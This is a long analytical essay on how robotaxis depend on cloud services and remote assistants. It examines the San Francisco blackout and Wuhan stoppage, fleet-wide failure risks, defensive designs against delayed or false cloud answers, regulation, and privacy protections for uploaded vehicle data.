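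### The argument for keeping the software on board

David Bruemmer, a robotics executive, defines autonomy as the ability to perform without outside help. In *Autonomy for Whom?* (Bruemmer, 2022), he describes sending robots into caves and behind thick concrete walls, where they couldn't rely on remote servers or satellite navigation. He accepts that a car may use a server, but wants companies to be honest about how that dependence affects reliability. He also says that companies' cars compare their position with maps on remote servers, but this doesn't fit every design, since Waymo has described keeping its maps on board.

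Alternatively, companies can use the cloud to train a large model and then train a smaller one to imitate it, as Waymo does. The smaller model runs in the car and has part of the larger one's ability without needing a connection during driving. It will make some mistakes that the larger model wouldn't, and an old chip may eventually be too slow to run any useful new model.

*Managing Bandwidth* answers the reliability objection by arguing that the network only improves cars that are already safe enough without it. It also describes offloading as "necessary and inevitable" for maximising safety. Both claims can be true, because a car can be safe enough to license and still have room to improve. But if an operator needs the cloud's extra accuracy to justify putting a car on the road, the cloud is not optional for that car.

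### A cloud that only gives advice

*Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a more limited role for the cloud. A small onboard model monitors the road and can slow or stop the car. When it detects a growing hazard, it queries a larger cloud model, which suggests an action such as "change lane". Onboard software then decides whether to follow the suggestion. Emergency braking is separate and also runs on board.

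The car discards advice about lane changes after five seconds and other advice after two. Before changing lane, it checks that the new lane runs in the same direction and is clear for at least 20 metres ahead and 10 metres behind. It makes the change at no more than 4 metres a second.

In a driving simulator, the car with only onboard software completed 30 of 40 runs. It failed the ten runs with roadworks because it stopped at the closure and didn't drive around it. With cloud advice, the car completed all 40. This version sent 54% fewer requests to the cloud than one that sent a request roughly every three seconds. No version crashed, but the emergency braking used exact positions from the simulator, which a real car wouldn't have.

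The roadworks result is encouraging for fail-safe design because the car got stuck without the cloud but stayed safe. A stuck car can still block a road, but a car that can't detect obstacles without its connection is a much bigger problem.

### Late and blocked answers

An attacker can disable a cloud model by delaying messages, without cutting the connection. In the 8-megabit example, 60 milliseconds of extra delay raises the bandwidth needed from 80 to 200 Mbps. If the link can't supply that, every answer will arrive too late, and a check that only confirms messages are arriving won't detect the problem.

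A delayed answer from the cloud can also delay the car's use of its onboard result. In the 2023 Berkeley design, a car that has an onboard result but is still waiting for the cloud doesn't act on that result until the deadline. If the onboard model takes 302 milliseconds and the deadline is 500, an attacker who delays the cloud's answer adds 198 milliseconds to each decision. At 50 km/h, the car travels nearly 3 metres in that time. In a safer design, the car would act on the onboard result immediately and refine it when the cloud's answer arrives.

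Old guidance from the cloud causes trouble even without an attacker. *AceVLN* (2026) describes how a robot keeps moving while it reuses guidance that the cloud produced from earlier images. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) proposes an onboard part that always acts on the latest guidance it has received, without waiting for more. This prevents the robot from freezing, but if someone blocks the link, the latest guidance may be minutes old. Each piece of guidance therefore needs an expiry time, which the car should count from when its own sensors captured the scene.

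A complete loss of connection is easier to detect, and the onboard model can take over at once. But the car may already be driving in a way that is safe only with the cloud model. Suppose the cloud model recognises a pedestrian at 80 metres and the onboard model at 60. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 80 metres from 28 metres per second (63 mph), but within 60 metres only from 24 (54 mph). If the car is doing 63 mph when the link fails, it can't stop in time for a pedestrian it detects at 60 metres. The car's maximum speed, and the weather and roads in which it may drive, must therefore depend only on what the onboard model can handle.

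### False answers

An onboard fallback model protects the car if the cloud fails to respond, but not if it sends a false answer. The 2023 design favors the cloud's answer because the cloud runs a larger model that should be more accurate. If that answer arrives first, the car discards the onboard result. An intruder who controls the cloud server could therefore report an empty road, and the car would ignore a child that its own model had detected. The Simplex pattern is safer in this respect because its monitor checks for danger as well as delay.

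Encryption wouldn't help if the cloud backend were compromised. Schafhalter and colleagues acknowledge that offloading increases the need for security, but they didn't test an attack.

One defence is to let the cloud add objects to the car's picture of the road but never remove any. A false answer could then make the car brake but couldn't hide a pedestrian. The car would lose the part of the accuracy gain that comes from correcting the onboard model's false alarms. An intruder could also invent obstacles to stop the car, so when only the cloud reports an object, the car should slow down and check its sensors again before braking hard.

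The car can check an answer from the cloud such as "change to the left lane" against its own sensors, but it can't easily check the guidance in systems like the one in *AceVLN*, which is a list of numbers that only another neural network can interpret. The confidence score in Ma and colleagues' design doesn't protect against an intruder, because the cloud model supplies the score. Their lane and distance checks are much better protection, because the car makes them with its own information.

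Updates to cloud models give attackers another opening. The car verifies signatures on new onboard software, but a company can replace a cloud model without sending the car anything, so the car's behaviour would change without any of the checks that protect a normal update. A company should therefore put cloud models through the same testing, signing and staged release as its driving software. A signature wouldn't prove which model a compromised server was running, so the car would still need its own checks.

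### Testing the fallback

If the cloud works nearly all the time, the company will learn little about how its cars drive without it. The Berkeley design reduces this problem because the onboard model also processes every image, so engineers can compare the two sets of results. But that comparison doesn't test the rest of the car's software, which may have become tuned to the cloud's more accurate results.

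Short interruptions would be common even in a good network. At ten decisions a second, the New York standard of one late answer in 100,000 allows each car a late answer every 2.8 hours. These interruptions would show whether a car can make a single decision without the cloud, but not whether it can drive without the cloud for an hour in heavy rain.

Ali and colleagues recommend certifying both the normal system and the switch to the fallback, and describe the return to normal after an attack as an unsolved problem. An attacker could interrupt the link every few seconds and make the car alternate between two models that place the same cyclist slightly differently. The car could limit this by staying with its onboard model for at least a minute after several missed deadlines.

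A company could also switch off the cloud on a random share of trips. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, 5% of trips would provide about 200,000 miles of driving without the cloud each week. If the cars brake hard more often or need more help on those trips, the fallback is getting worse. The company should run this test only after showing that the onboard software is safe by itself. If it isn't willing to run the test, the cars probably depend on the cloud too much.

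### Which functions may depend on the cloud

Ali and colleagues' deadline test requires the time to sense, upload, compute, download and act to fit, with high probability, within the time available for the decision. They conclude that collision avoidance and emergency stops should generally run on the vehicle or close to it, while the cloud suits long-term planning and fleet coordination. But a car's emergency braking should run on the car itself, because someone could jam the radio link to even a nearby server.

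The deadline test is necessary, but it doesn't rule out a false answer that arrives on time. To cover attacks as well, a stricter rule is that **a function may depend on the cloud only if the vehicle stays safe when the answer is missing, late or false.** A function that fails this test may still use the cloud for extra accuracy, as long as a complete onboard version runs at the same time and the cloud can't overrule the onboard version's warnings.

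| Function | If no answer arrives | If the answer is false | Role for the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking and steering | A collision within seconds | A collision within seconds | None |
| Detecting road users | The car can't see where it is going | A hidden pedestrian or an invented obstacle | May add objects, never remove them |
| Predicting movement | The car misjudges a cyclist's path | The car pulls out in front of the cyclist | May add possible paths to the onboard ones |
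| Advice on passing roadworks | The car waits | A slow move into a lane that the car has checked | May depend on it |
| Choosing a route | The car keeps its old route or parks | A detour, if the ADS obeys road rules and closures | May depend on it |
| Training new models | No immediate effect | A bad model, unless tests catch it | May depend on it, with signed updates |

Whether a function passes the test can depend on the design. Advice on roadworks passes only because the car checks the lane itself. Without confirmation from another source, a cloud model's "no" to the question of whether a school bus's stop signals are active would fail, as would the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin.

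A car that follows this rule will sometimes drive more slowly than a cloud-assisted car could, and it will sometimes wait at a closure that a larger model could have steered it around. These delays are acceptable for one car, but if a thousand cars lose the same cloud service at the same moment, they can block a city's streets even if each has stopped safely.

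## When many vehicles depend on the same remote service

A whole fleet can stop without an attack. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent more requests than their remote assistants could promptly answer. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Nobody has reported evidence of an attack in either case.

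### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent an assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

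In January, Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's robotaxi regulators, a timeline of the day.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | The first signals went dark, and the cars had no notable problems |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had power cuts |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and answers slowed |
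| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspended rides and hurried to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. Waymo cautioned that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The total counts stops, about two for each car, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

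At least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's phone line for first responders. The surge in requests had slowed that line too, so the city struggled to reach the company when it needed cars moved.

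The explanation that the assistants had too many requests comes from Waymo itself. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. This could have delayed or blocked some requests, but Waymo did not mention lost connections in either of its accounts. At a city hearing in March, a supervisor asked whether having assistants in the Philippines had made things worse. Waymo's product director said their location "had no implications", which is plausible because network delay is tiny compared with a wait of minutes.

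Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* and argued that giving the vehicles more autonomy could have resolved the jams. The two views are compatible, since better management would have taken cars off the road sooner and more independent cars would have sent fewer requests to remote staff.

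### How the backlog grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests arrived or how long each answer took, so a worked example needs some assumptions. If each request takes 30 seconds, the roughly 70 assistants that Waymo has on duty can clear 140 a minute between them. The queue stays short as long as fewer than that arrive. If 300 arrive every minute, then after ten minutes:

backlog = (300 − 140) × 10 = 1,600 requests

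wait for a new request = 1,600 ÷ 140 ≈ 11 minutes

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 60 a minute, the assistants shorten the queue by 80 requests a minute and need another 20 minutes to clear it.

This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car that is already waiting doesn't send another. If the 300 requests a minute come from the 829 cars in the blackout area, each moving car sends one about every 2.8 minutes. As more cars stop, fewer requests arrive, until they match the 140 a minute that the assistants can handle. Although each wait then lasts only about three minutes, about 440 cars, more than half of those in the area, are stopped at any moment.

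The real surge was probably milder or shorter than this. At 140 stops a minute, vehicles would have made 7,700 three-minute stops in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended rides, nearly five times as many as Waymo logged in 11 hours.

The first, simpler calculation is still useful for comparing remedies:

| Assistants | Requests per minute | Backlog after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
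| 70 | 300 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| 140 | 300 | 200 | 43 seconds |
| 70 | 150 | 100 | 43 seconds |

Halving the number of requests that vehicles send to a remote service shortens the wait as much as doubling the service's staff. It is also likely to be cheaper, and a vehicle that can resolve a problem on board doesn't need a connection to do so.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving calls at about 9 p.m., according to EVMagz. Cars had stopped on city roads, including elevated highways. A traffic officer estimated that the outage affected at least 100 cars, GDN Online reported. The police said that passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt, although the officer said some had hesitated to step into heavy traffic. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, July 2026) put the number at 80 to 100 cars and mentioned several rear-end collisions. Baidu doesn't publish the size of its fleet, so outsiders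 can't tell what share of it stopped.

Passengers' attempts to get help went very differently. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), said the car moved jerkily from the start, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Another passenger, in 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said that calls made with the emergency button disconnected every time and that it took more than 20 calls to customer service before anyone answered.

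There are several explanations of the cause, and only one of them is official.

| Who gave it | Explanation | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan traffic police | A "system failure" | Preliminary official statement |
| Apollo Go customer service | A network problem | Staff replies, with no formal statement from Baidu |
| Industry analysts | A cloud communication fault or a flaw in the algorithms set off a "safe stop" | Speculation |
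| 凤凰网, in July | The cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were | Press claim with no named source |

The analysts' view comes from TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. They do not seem to have done so by early December 2026, and FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had not disclosed the cause either.

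Other operators need to know the cause because the remedy depends on it. If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, they needed an onboard system that could pull them over without it. Releasing software in stages would have been a better defence against a bug in the driving software, which even a perfect connection would not have prevented. The first passenger's account fits either explanation. The SOS call went through, so a complete loss of mobile coverage at that spot is unlikely, but Baidu's servers could still have failed. The jerky driving could equally mean that something was wrong on board.

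### Why cars that stop safely can still block a city

Engineers usually assess one vehicle at a time, which can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, roughly Axios's figure for Waymo in San Francisco, and each one stops in a traffic lane for five minutes once every 100 hours. If the stops are independent, fewer than one car is blocking a lane at any moment, on average. If a shared service causes all the stops, all 1,000 cars block lanes at the same time. Each car has the same record in both cases, so a safety case based on single vehicles would not show the difference.

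Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car. When cars stop at many junctions at once, the queues behind them reach other junctions and trap tow trucks. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, and that freeing them might require moving certain cars first. This is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately. A trapped car may have sent the first request for help and the car blocking it the 900th, so answering the first request would not free either car.

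Recovery is slow if crews have to go to the cars. With ten crews and half an hour per car, the last of 100 cars would be stuck for five hours.

The event that causes an emergency can also disable the backup plan. In San Francisco, the power cut that turned off the traffic signals also affected the facilities where Waymo would normally send its cars. An operator that plans to recall its fleet in an emergency therefore needs parking places that are usable without electricity, and enough charge in each car to reach them.

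Waiting at a junction may be the safest choice for the people near a car but still delay an ambulance for someone a mile away. A team that includes this harm in its threat analysis would have to rate the loss of a fleet service as a safety risk, even if every car can reach a minimal risk condition without the service.

### How an attacker could seek the same result

To block a city, an attacker may only need to disable, overload or corrupt something that all the cars use.

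| Shared service | Accidental failure | Deliberate version | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | A blackout multiplies questions | Flooding the service with requests | Onboard answers; authenticated requests, with a limit for each car |
| Backend servers | A faulty setting | Overloading the servers or shutting them down | Cars that can finish a trip or park without the backend |
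| Certificate authority | A certificate expires unnoticed | Cancelling genuine certificates with a stolen key | Staggered expiry dates and a separate spare authority |
| Update channel | A bug in a new release | A malicious release | Several signing keys and staged delivery |
| Mobile network | Masts lose power | Jamming | Onboard fallback; a second carrier also helps with failures at one company |

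When the assistants are already busy, a small increase in requests can overload them. At 130 requests a minute, the 70 assistants in the example just keep up. At 150, the backlog grows by ten a minute, or 600 an hour. An attacker can also choose when to strike, and the worst time would be during a fire or flood, when the service is already close to its limit and the streets need to be clear.

As with a single car, the operator first responds to an attack the same way as to an accident, by reducing the number of cars on the road and letting the rest drive without the service. Staff need to rule out an intruder before they restore the service.

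### Remedies and their costs

Waymo's main changes since the blackout reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars and help detect a surge sooner. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout. This gives cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations at dark signals. An internal alert warns of a sudden rise in these requests. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of rides, so an earlier warning could have helped a great deal.

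When a car crosses without confirmation, nobody checks its decision. If cars were wrong at one dark signal in 1,000, they would make seven bad decisions in a day with 7,000 crossings, and the ADS would have to catch them with its ordinary checks for cross traffic. An intruder might also forge the blackout mark, because it is a message from the backend. A car should therefore use the mark only when its own cameras detect a dark signal, so that a false mark can't affect how it behaves at a working signal.

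Cars could also share answers. If an assistant confirms that the lights at a junction have no power, every car that arrives in the next 15 minutes could reuse that answer. If ten cars arrived in that time, one request would replace ten. But a wrong answer would also reach all ten cars, and a correct one can soon go out of date. Police officers directed traffic at some San Francisco junctions during the blackout, and a car that relied on an old answer might ignore them. The stored answer should therefore expire quickly and include only the state of the lights, never permission to move.

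Independent regional services would stop a fault in one region from spreading to others. Each region would have its own servers, keys and release schedule, which costs more and gives engineers more systems to patch. To limit a stoppage like the one in Wuhan, where all the stopped cars were in one city, the operator would have to divide the city's fleet between two services. If a fault in one service had caused the stoppage, about half as many cars would have stopped.

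Staff should be able to help any region, but through a separate connection to each, so that their shared software doesn't become another common cause of failure. If they were instead divided into five groups of 14, each group could clear only 28 requests a minute. In the example, San Francisco's backlog would then grow by 272 requests a minute instead of 160, while assistants for quieter cities had little to do.

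Staggering updates means the last cars wait longer for an urgent repair. Operators should stagger reconnections too. If 1,000 cars all try to reconnect in the second after a server recovers, they may overload it again. If each car instead waits a random time of up to five minutes, the server handles only three or four a second, and the delay matters little to cars that can drive without the server.

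A regulator could limit the number of vehicles per assistant. Waymo has about 43, going by its published figures. A limit of 20 would require 150 assistants on duty, who could just keep up with 300 requests a minute. Filling the 80 additional posts around the clock would take about 340 more people working 40-hour weeks. Most of these people would have little to do on a normal day, and a larger surge would still overwhelm the team.

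A limit based on actual waiting time would be better. If new requests wait more than a minute, for example, the system could stop offering rides and tell cars without passengers to park. This would inconvenience people who need a ride, and hundreds of cars would have to find kerb space. The limit could also trigger needlessly, but a few unnecessary pauses would do less harm than blocked junctions.

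The line for first responders should have its own staff, because the 53-minute wait came when callers most needed an answer. Firefighters also need a way to move a car without calling anyone. KQED quoted a fire department official as saying that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it themselves.

Outage drills would show whether these measures work together. An operator could begin in simulation, then cut the remote service to ten cars on a closed site, and later to a small part of the fleet on quiet streets at night. City dispatchers should take part and time how long they take to reach a person. A drill on public roads could block a street, so tow crews need to be ready nearby. San Francisco's officials have started some of the planning. SFCTA is working with a neighbouring county, under a federal grant, to develop shared emergency protocols.

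The first priority should be for vehicles to handle common situations onboard, because this helps both when requests to the remote service surge and when the connection is lost. None of the other measures can make up for a car that can't handle a dark traffic light without remote help.

### How China and the United States responded

After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles nationwide. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the suspension also stopped companies from expanding test projects or starting new ones, and local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. It affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, although only Baidu's cars had stopped. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reports that the authorities were granting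 permits again by late July. Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Momenta received a licence to test in Shenzhen.

Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. Residents reported hailing its cars again in three districts from early August, though some in one district waited a long time without finding a car. In November, local officials were still describing road tests in a single district before a phased commercial return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). The August service was therefore limited at best.

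China's mandatory standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027, could do more than the suspension to prevent a repeat. 凤凰网 reported that the June draft required the automated driving system to rely on its onboard systems, rather than a remote person, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The government presented the rules in August (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). Requirements for individual vehicles still leave a gap, because 100 cars could each make a permitted stop in their lane and together block a ring road.

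In the United States, most of the pressure has come from San Francisco. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Three days after the deadline, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic leaving the Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Heavy traffic caused the problem, and there was no sign that a remote service had failed, but the city again had to deal with many stranded cars at once.

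Mayor Daniel Lurie cited both events in a letter to the state's transportation secretary, according to ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). He wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed on 4 July. He asked for overrides that work and for proof that the companies' systems can handle large incidents. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), a November order took Waymo off California's freeways for a different reason, its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

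Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking, because the company had already identified improvements. But Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how operators use remote assistance.

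Cummings has the stronger case, because outsiders can't check whether the improvements are enough. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their assistants step in. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. Before allowing an operator to expand its fleet, a regulator could require it to report its peak request rate and longest waiting time.

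## Limiting and protecting the data kept in the cloud

Exposed cloud data is harder to notice than a stopped fleet, because the vehicles keep driving as well as before. A company may not learn for months that outsiders can copy its stored data. The copying harms the passengers, owners and passers-by recorded in the files, and a software update cannot retrieve the copies.

### What vehicles upload, and who wants it

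| Data | Who wants it, and why | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Dispatchers, to send cars; engineers, to study wear; police | Homes, workplaces, a visit to a clinic |
| Outside video | Remote assistants, to answer a question; police, as evidence | Faces and number plates of passers-by |
| Cabin video and audio | Support staff, to help a rider | Companions and conversations |
| Fault logs | Mechanics, to plan repairs | Little, unless they include location |
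| Crash records | Investigators, insurers and regulators | Who or what caused the crash |
| Training clips | Engineers who train driving models | The same as outside video, in bulk |

Companies can do without some of this data. Motional's remote staff can't see or hear the cabin, according to its letter to Senator Markey. That is a good rule for driving advice, because staff don't need to see a passenger to judge a blocked lane. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* says the cabin microphone sends audio only when a rider contacts support or a safety event requires help. In its invitation-only early-access programme, however, Tesla collects cabin camera and sound data from riders by default.

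Passers-by recorded by a car's cameras can't change its settings. In July 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over test drives in 2019, when cameras on a car recorded the surrounding traffic to test and train a driver-assistance system. The authority found four violations of EU privacy law, according to Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022). Carmakers can reduce their need for customers' video by collecting road data with clearly marked company cars, as Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes. But a few test cars will record far fewer rare events than a whole fleet.

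### The Volkswagen exposure

In 2024 Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, left movement data from customers' electric cars accessible to outsiders. An anonymous whistleblower discovered the exposure, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, made it public that December with the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Flüpke and Kreil's *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* reports that 807,357 cars were affected.

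For 468,721 of these, the stored coordinates had six decimal places, a precision of about 10 centimetres. A car's satellite receiver is usually wrong by a few metres, so the real accuracy was lower, but still enough to identify a driveway. The other 338,636 cars had coordinates with one decimal place, a precision of about 10 kilometres. Judging by the model counts, the precise positions came from Volkswagens and Seats and the coarse ones from Audis and Škodas.

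The files held 893 million positions from about two years, or roughly 1,100 per car. According to BornCity's *VW data leak*, cars recorded their position when the driver switched them off, so the data showed where people parked and when. The data covered 35 Hamburg police patrol cars and cars in the garage of Germany's foreign intelligence service. Outsiders could also access over 600,000 customer records with names and email addresses, some of which included home addresses and phone numbers.

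The storage mistake was a copy of an application's working memory that outsiders could download. It contained the login details for Cariad's Amazon storage, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*. The error dated from that summer (Digital Trends' *Location data for 800,000 cars exposed online for months*). In a statement quoted by Evertiq, Volkswagen insisted that extracting customers' data had taken great expertise and required bypassing several security mechanisms. Flüpke and Kreil list more ordinary oversights, saying that somebody forgot to switch off a diagnostic function, shorten the coordinates and disable one of the compromised passwords.

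Cariad closed the gap within hours of hearing about it and found no sign that anyone else had used it, but its analysis was unfinished when heise online reported this. Encrypting the storage in the usual way would have made no difference, because a cloud service decrypts files for anyone with a valid login.

Limiting the precision of the location data would have helped most. Coordinates given to one decimal place locate a car in northern Germany only to within an area of about 7 by 11 kilometres, which is large enough to hide a home in most places. Cariad said it collected the data to improve batteries, and the Audi and Škoda records suggest that this work didn't require exact parking locations.

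A retention limit would have given drivers only partial protection. If Cariad had deleted positions after 30 days, a thief would have found about 46 per car instead of 1,100. That would have hidden a single visit to a clinic the year before, but 46 positions are still enough to work out where someone lives and works. A thief who came back every month could also have built up a longer history.

Linus Neumann, the club's spokesman, said the real problem was that the data had been collected and stored for so long, and that the poor protection only added to it. I think he is right about the exact positions, because a leak cannot expose data that the company never collected.

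### Who should hold the key?

With encryption at rest, the company stores files in encrypted form. How well this protects the data depends on who can decrypt the files. The company can also leave data in the vehicle, so that there is no copy in the cloud to protect.

| Design | What a breach of the servers reveals | What an investigator can recover | What training loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator holds the key | Everything, if the intruder gets the key or a login that can use it | Everything the operator still has | Nothing |
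| The operator lacks the key | File sizes, times and usually which vehicle sent them | Everything, if the key holders cooperate and haven't lost the key | All of it, unless the key holders release clips |
| Data stays on board until an event | Only clips that vehicles have already sent | The event, if the vehicle noticed it and its storage survived | Most ordinary driving, and mistakes that set off no trigger |

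The operator-held key still protects against a stolen disk, and it is the only practical choice for fault logs that mechanics read every day. A company can reduce the damage from a stolen login by giving each type of data its own key and letting each program use only the keys it needs.

To keep the operator from reading a recording, the vehicle makes a new symmetric key for each trip, encrypts the recording with it, and then encrypts that key with somebody else's public key. A rider could hold the matching private key, but riders lose phones, and a rider who caused a crash has a reason to lose one. Splitting the private key between several organisations is safer. Suppose the operator, a regulator and an independent trustee each receive one share:

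share(x) = key + r × x (mod p), for x = 1, 2 and 3

Here r is a random number that nobody keeps, and p is a large prime. One share alone reveals nothing about the key. Any two are enough, for example:

key = 2 × share(1) − share(2) (mod p)

An intruder who takes over the operator's servers gets only one share of the decryption key and files they cannot read. The regulator and the trustee can together open a crash recording even if the operator refuses or goes bankrupt. They could also open recordings that nobody should see, so each opening needs a legal basis and an entry in a public log. The police would have to persuade two organisations, instead of one, to open a recording.

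Keeping data on board costs little. Fezeu and colleagues gave a rate of 8 megabits per second for one camera. At that rate, five cameras produce about 290 gigabytes in a 16-hour day, which fits on an ordinary drive. The vehicle overwrites the oldest video unless an incident occurs. Tesla uses a version of this approach, sending clips up to 30 seconds long after a collision, an airbag deployment or a rider's emergency stop.

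A system that saved video only after collisions would have kept nothing when the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus, because nobody crashed. A request for remote assistance should therefore also trigger saving, and the vehicle should hold everything for a few days in case a witness complains. As with speed caps, the vehicle itself must enforce the triggers and limit how much it sends. Otherwise, an intruder in the backend could order every car to upload its drive.

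In its public statements, Tesla refers to several of these designs but does not specify which applies to which data. According to its rider notice, robotaxi data is by default separate from the rider's account, in a form "that Tesla cannot decrypt", or inaccessible until there is a safety event, consent or another legal basis. In its March 2026 letter to Markey, the company mentioned only "encrypted or de-identified formats", which would also describe files for which Tesla holds the key.

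### Why assistance and training need readable video

A live session can use strict end-to-end encryption between the vehicle and one assistant's workstation. But the backend then couldn't shrink the pictures for a poor connection, and handing the session to a colleague would require new keys. The company would also have no central recording for checking the assistant's work.

Companies want that recording, and Aurora starts one as soon as a specialist opens the assistance tool. May Mobility doesn't keep the raw stream after a session, but it records its assistants' screens during their shifts, and those recordings presumably show much of the same video. Deleting the stream does little to protect the data if the screen recordings follow different rules.

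Training conflicts with end-to-end encryption more deeply, because the company itself has to be able to read the video. People must label clips, engineers must review the ones a model got wrong, and computers process the whole collection many times. Three techniques reduce how much readable video the company needs.

**Blurring** hides faces and number plates, ideally before the video leaves the vehicle. It may reduce recognition accuracy only slightly. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang et al., 2022) found that accuracy on general photographs fell by no more than about one percentage point. Driving is a harder case because a pedestrian's face shows whether they have seen the car. Blurred video can also still reveal the house in the background and the time of day, so blurring can't replace limits on location data.

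With **on-device selection**, the vehicle searches its own video and sends only clips that match a request, such as cones in a bus lane. This greatly reduces the amount of data sent, but the clips are still readable. The vehicle also can't select clips of objects it failed to recognise, which are the ones engineers most need. Sending a small random sample of video as well would catch some of them.

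**Federated learning** leaves the video in the vehicles. Each one trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back the changed model weights, which the server averages:

new model = Σ (clips in vehicle k ÷ all clips) × model from vehicle k

Federated learning still requires labels, and engineers can't inspect a failure if its data stays in the car. It can also require large transfers. A model with 100 million weights of two bytes each takes 200 megabytes per round, as much as six or seven 30-second clips from one camera. The model updates can also reveal the data used to train them. Zhu, Liu and Han, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), reconstructed training images from such updates, at least for very small batches. A hacked vehicle could also send false updates, so the server has to limit the influence of each one.

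### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the conflict altogether, because a server can calculate with the encrypted data and never see the contents. In the Paillier scheme, for instance, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

An operator could add up how often its cars braked hard at each junction without learning which cars did so, provided somebody else held the decryption key. With a common key size, each encrypted count takes 512 bytes instead of the usual 4, which is still small enough for a daily report.

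Neural networks need far more computation. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach et al., 2016) took 250 seconds to recognise handwritten digits in encrypted images of 28 by 28 pixels, although one run could handle 4,096 images. *HyPHEN* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) took 14.7 seconds on a graphics processor to classify an encrypted image of a size common in research. A car at 50 km/h travels about 200 metres in that time. Training requires many passes through the images, and at this speed a single pass through a million of them would take the processor 170 days.

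These figures are a few years old and will have improved, but the method would have to become more than a hundred times faster to meet even a 100-millisecond driving deadline. For now, encrypted computing is suitable for fleet statistics but not for video. Ali and colleagues still list the trade-off between privacy and performance as an open problem in cloud-assisted control.

### Crash records and retention periods

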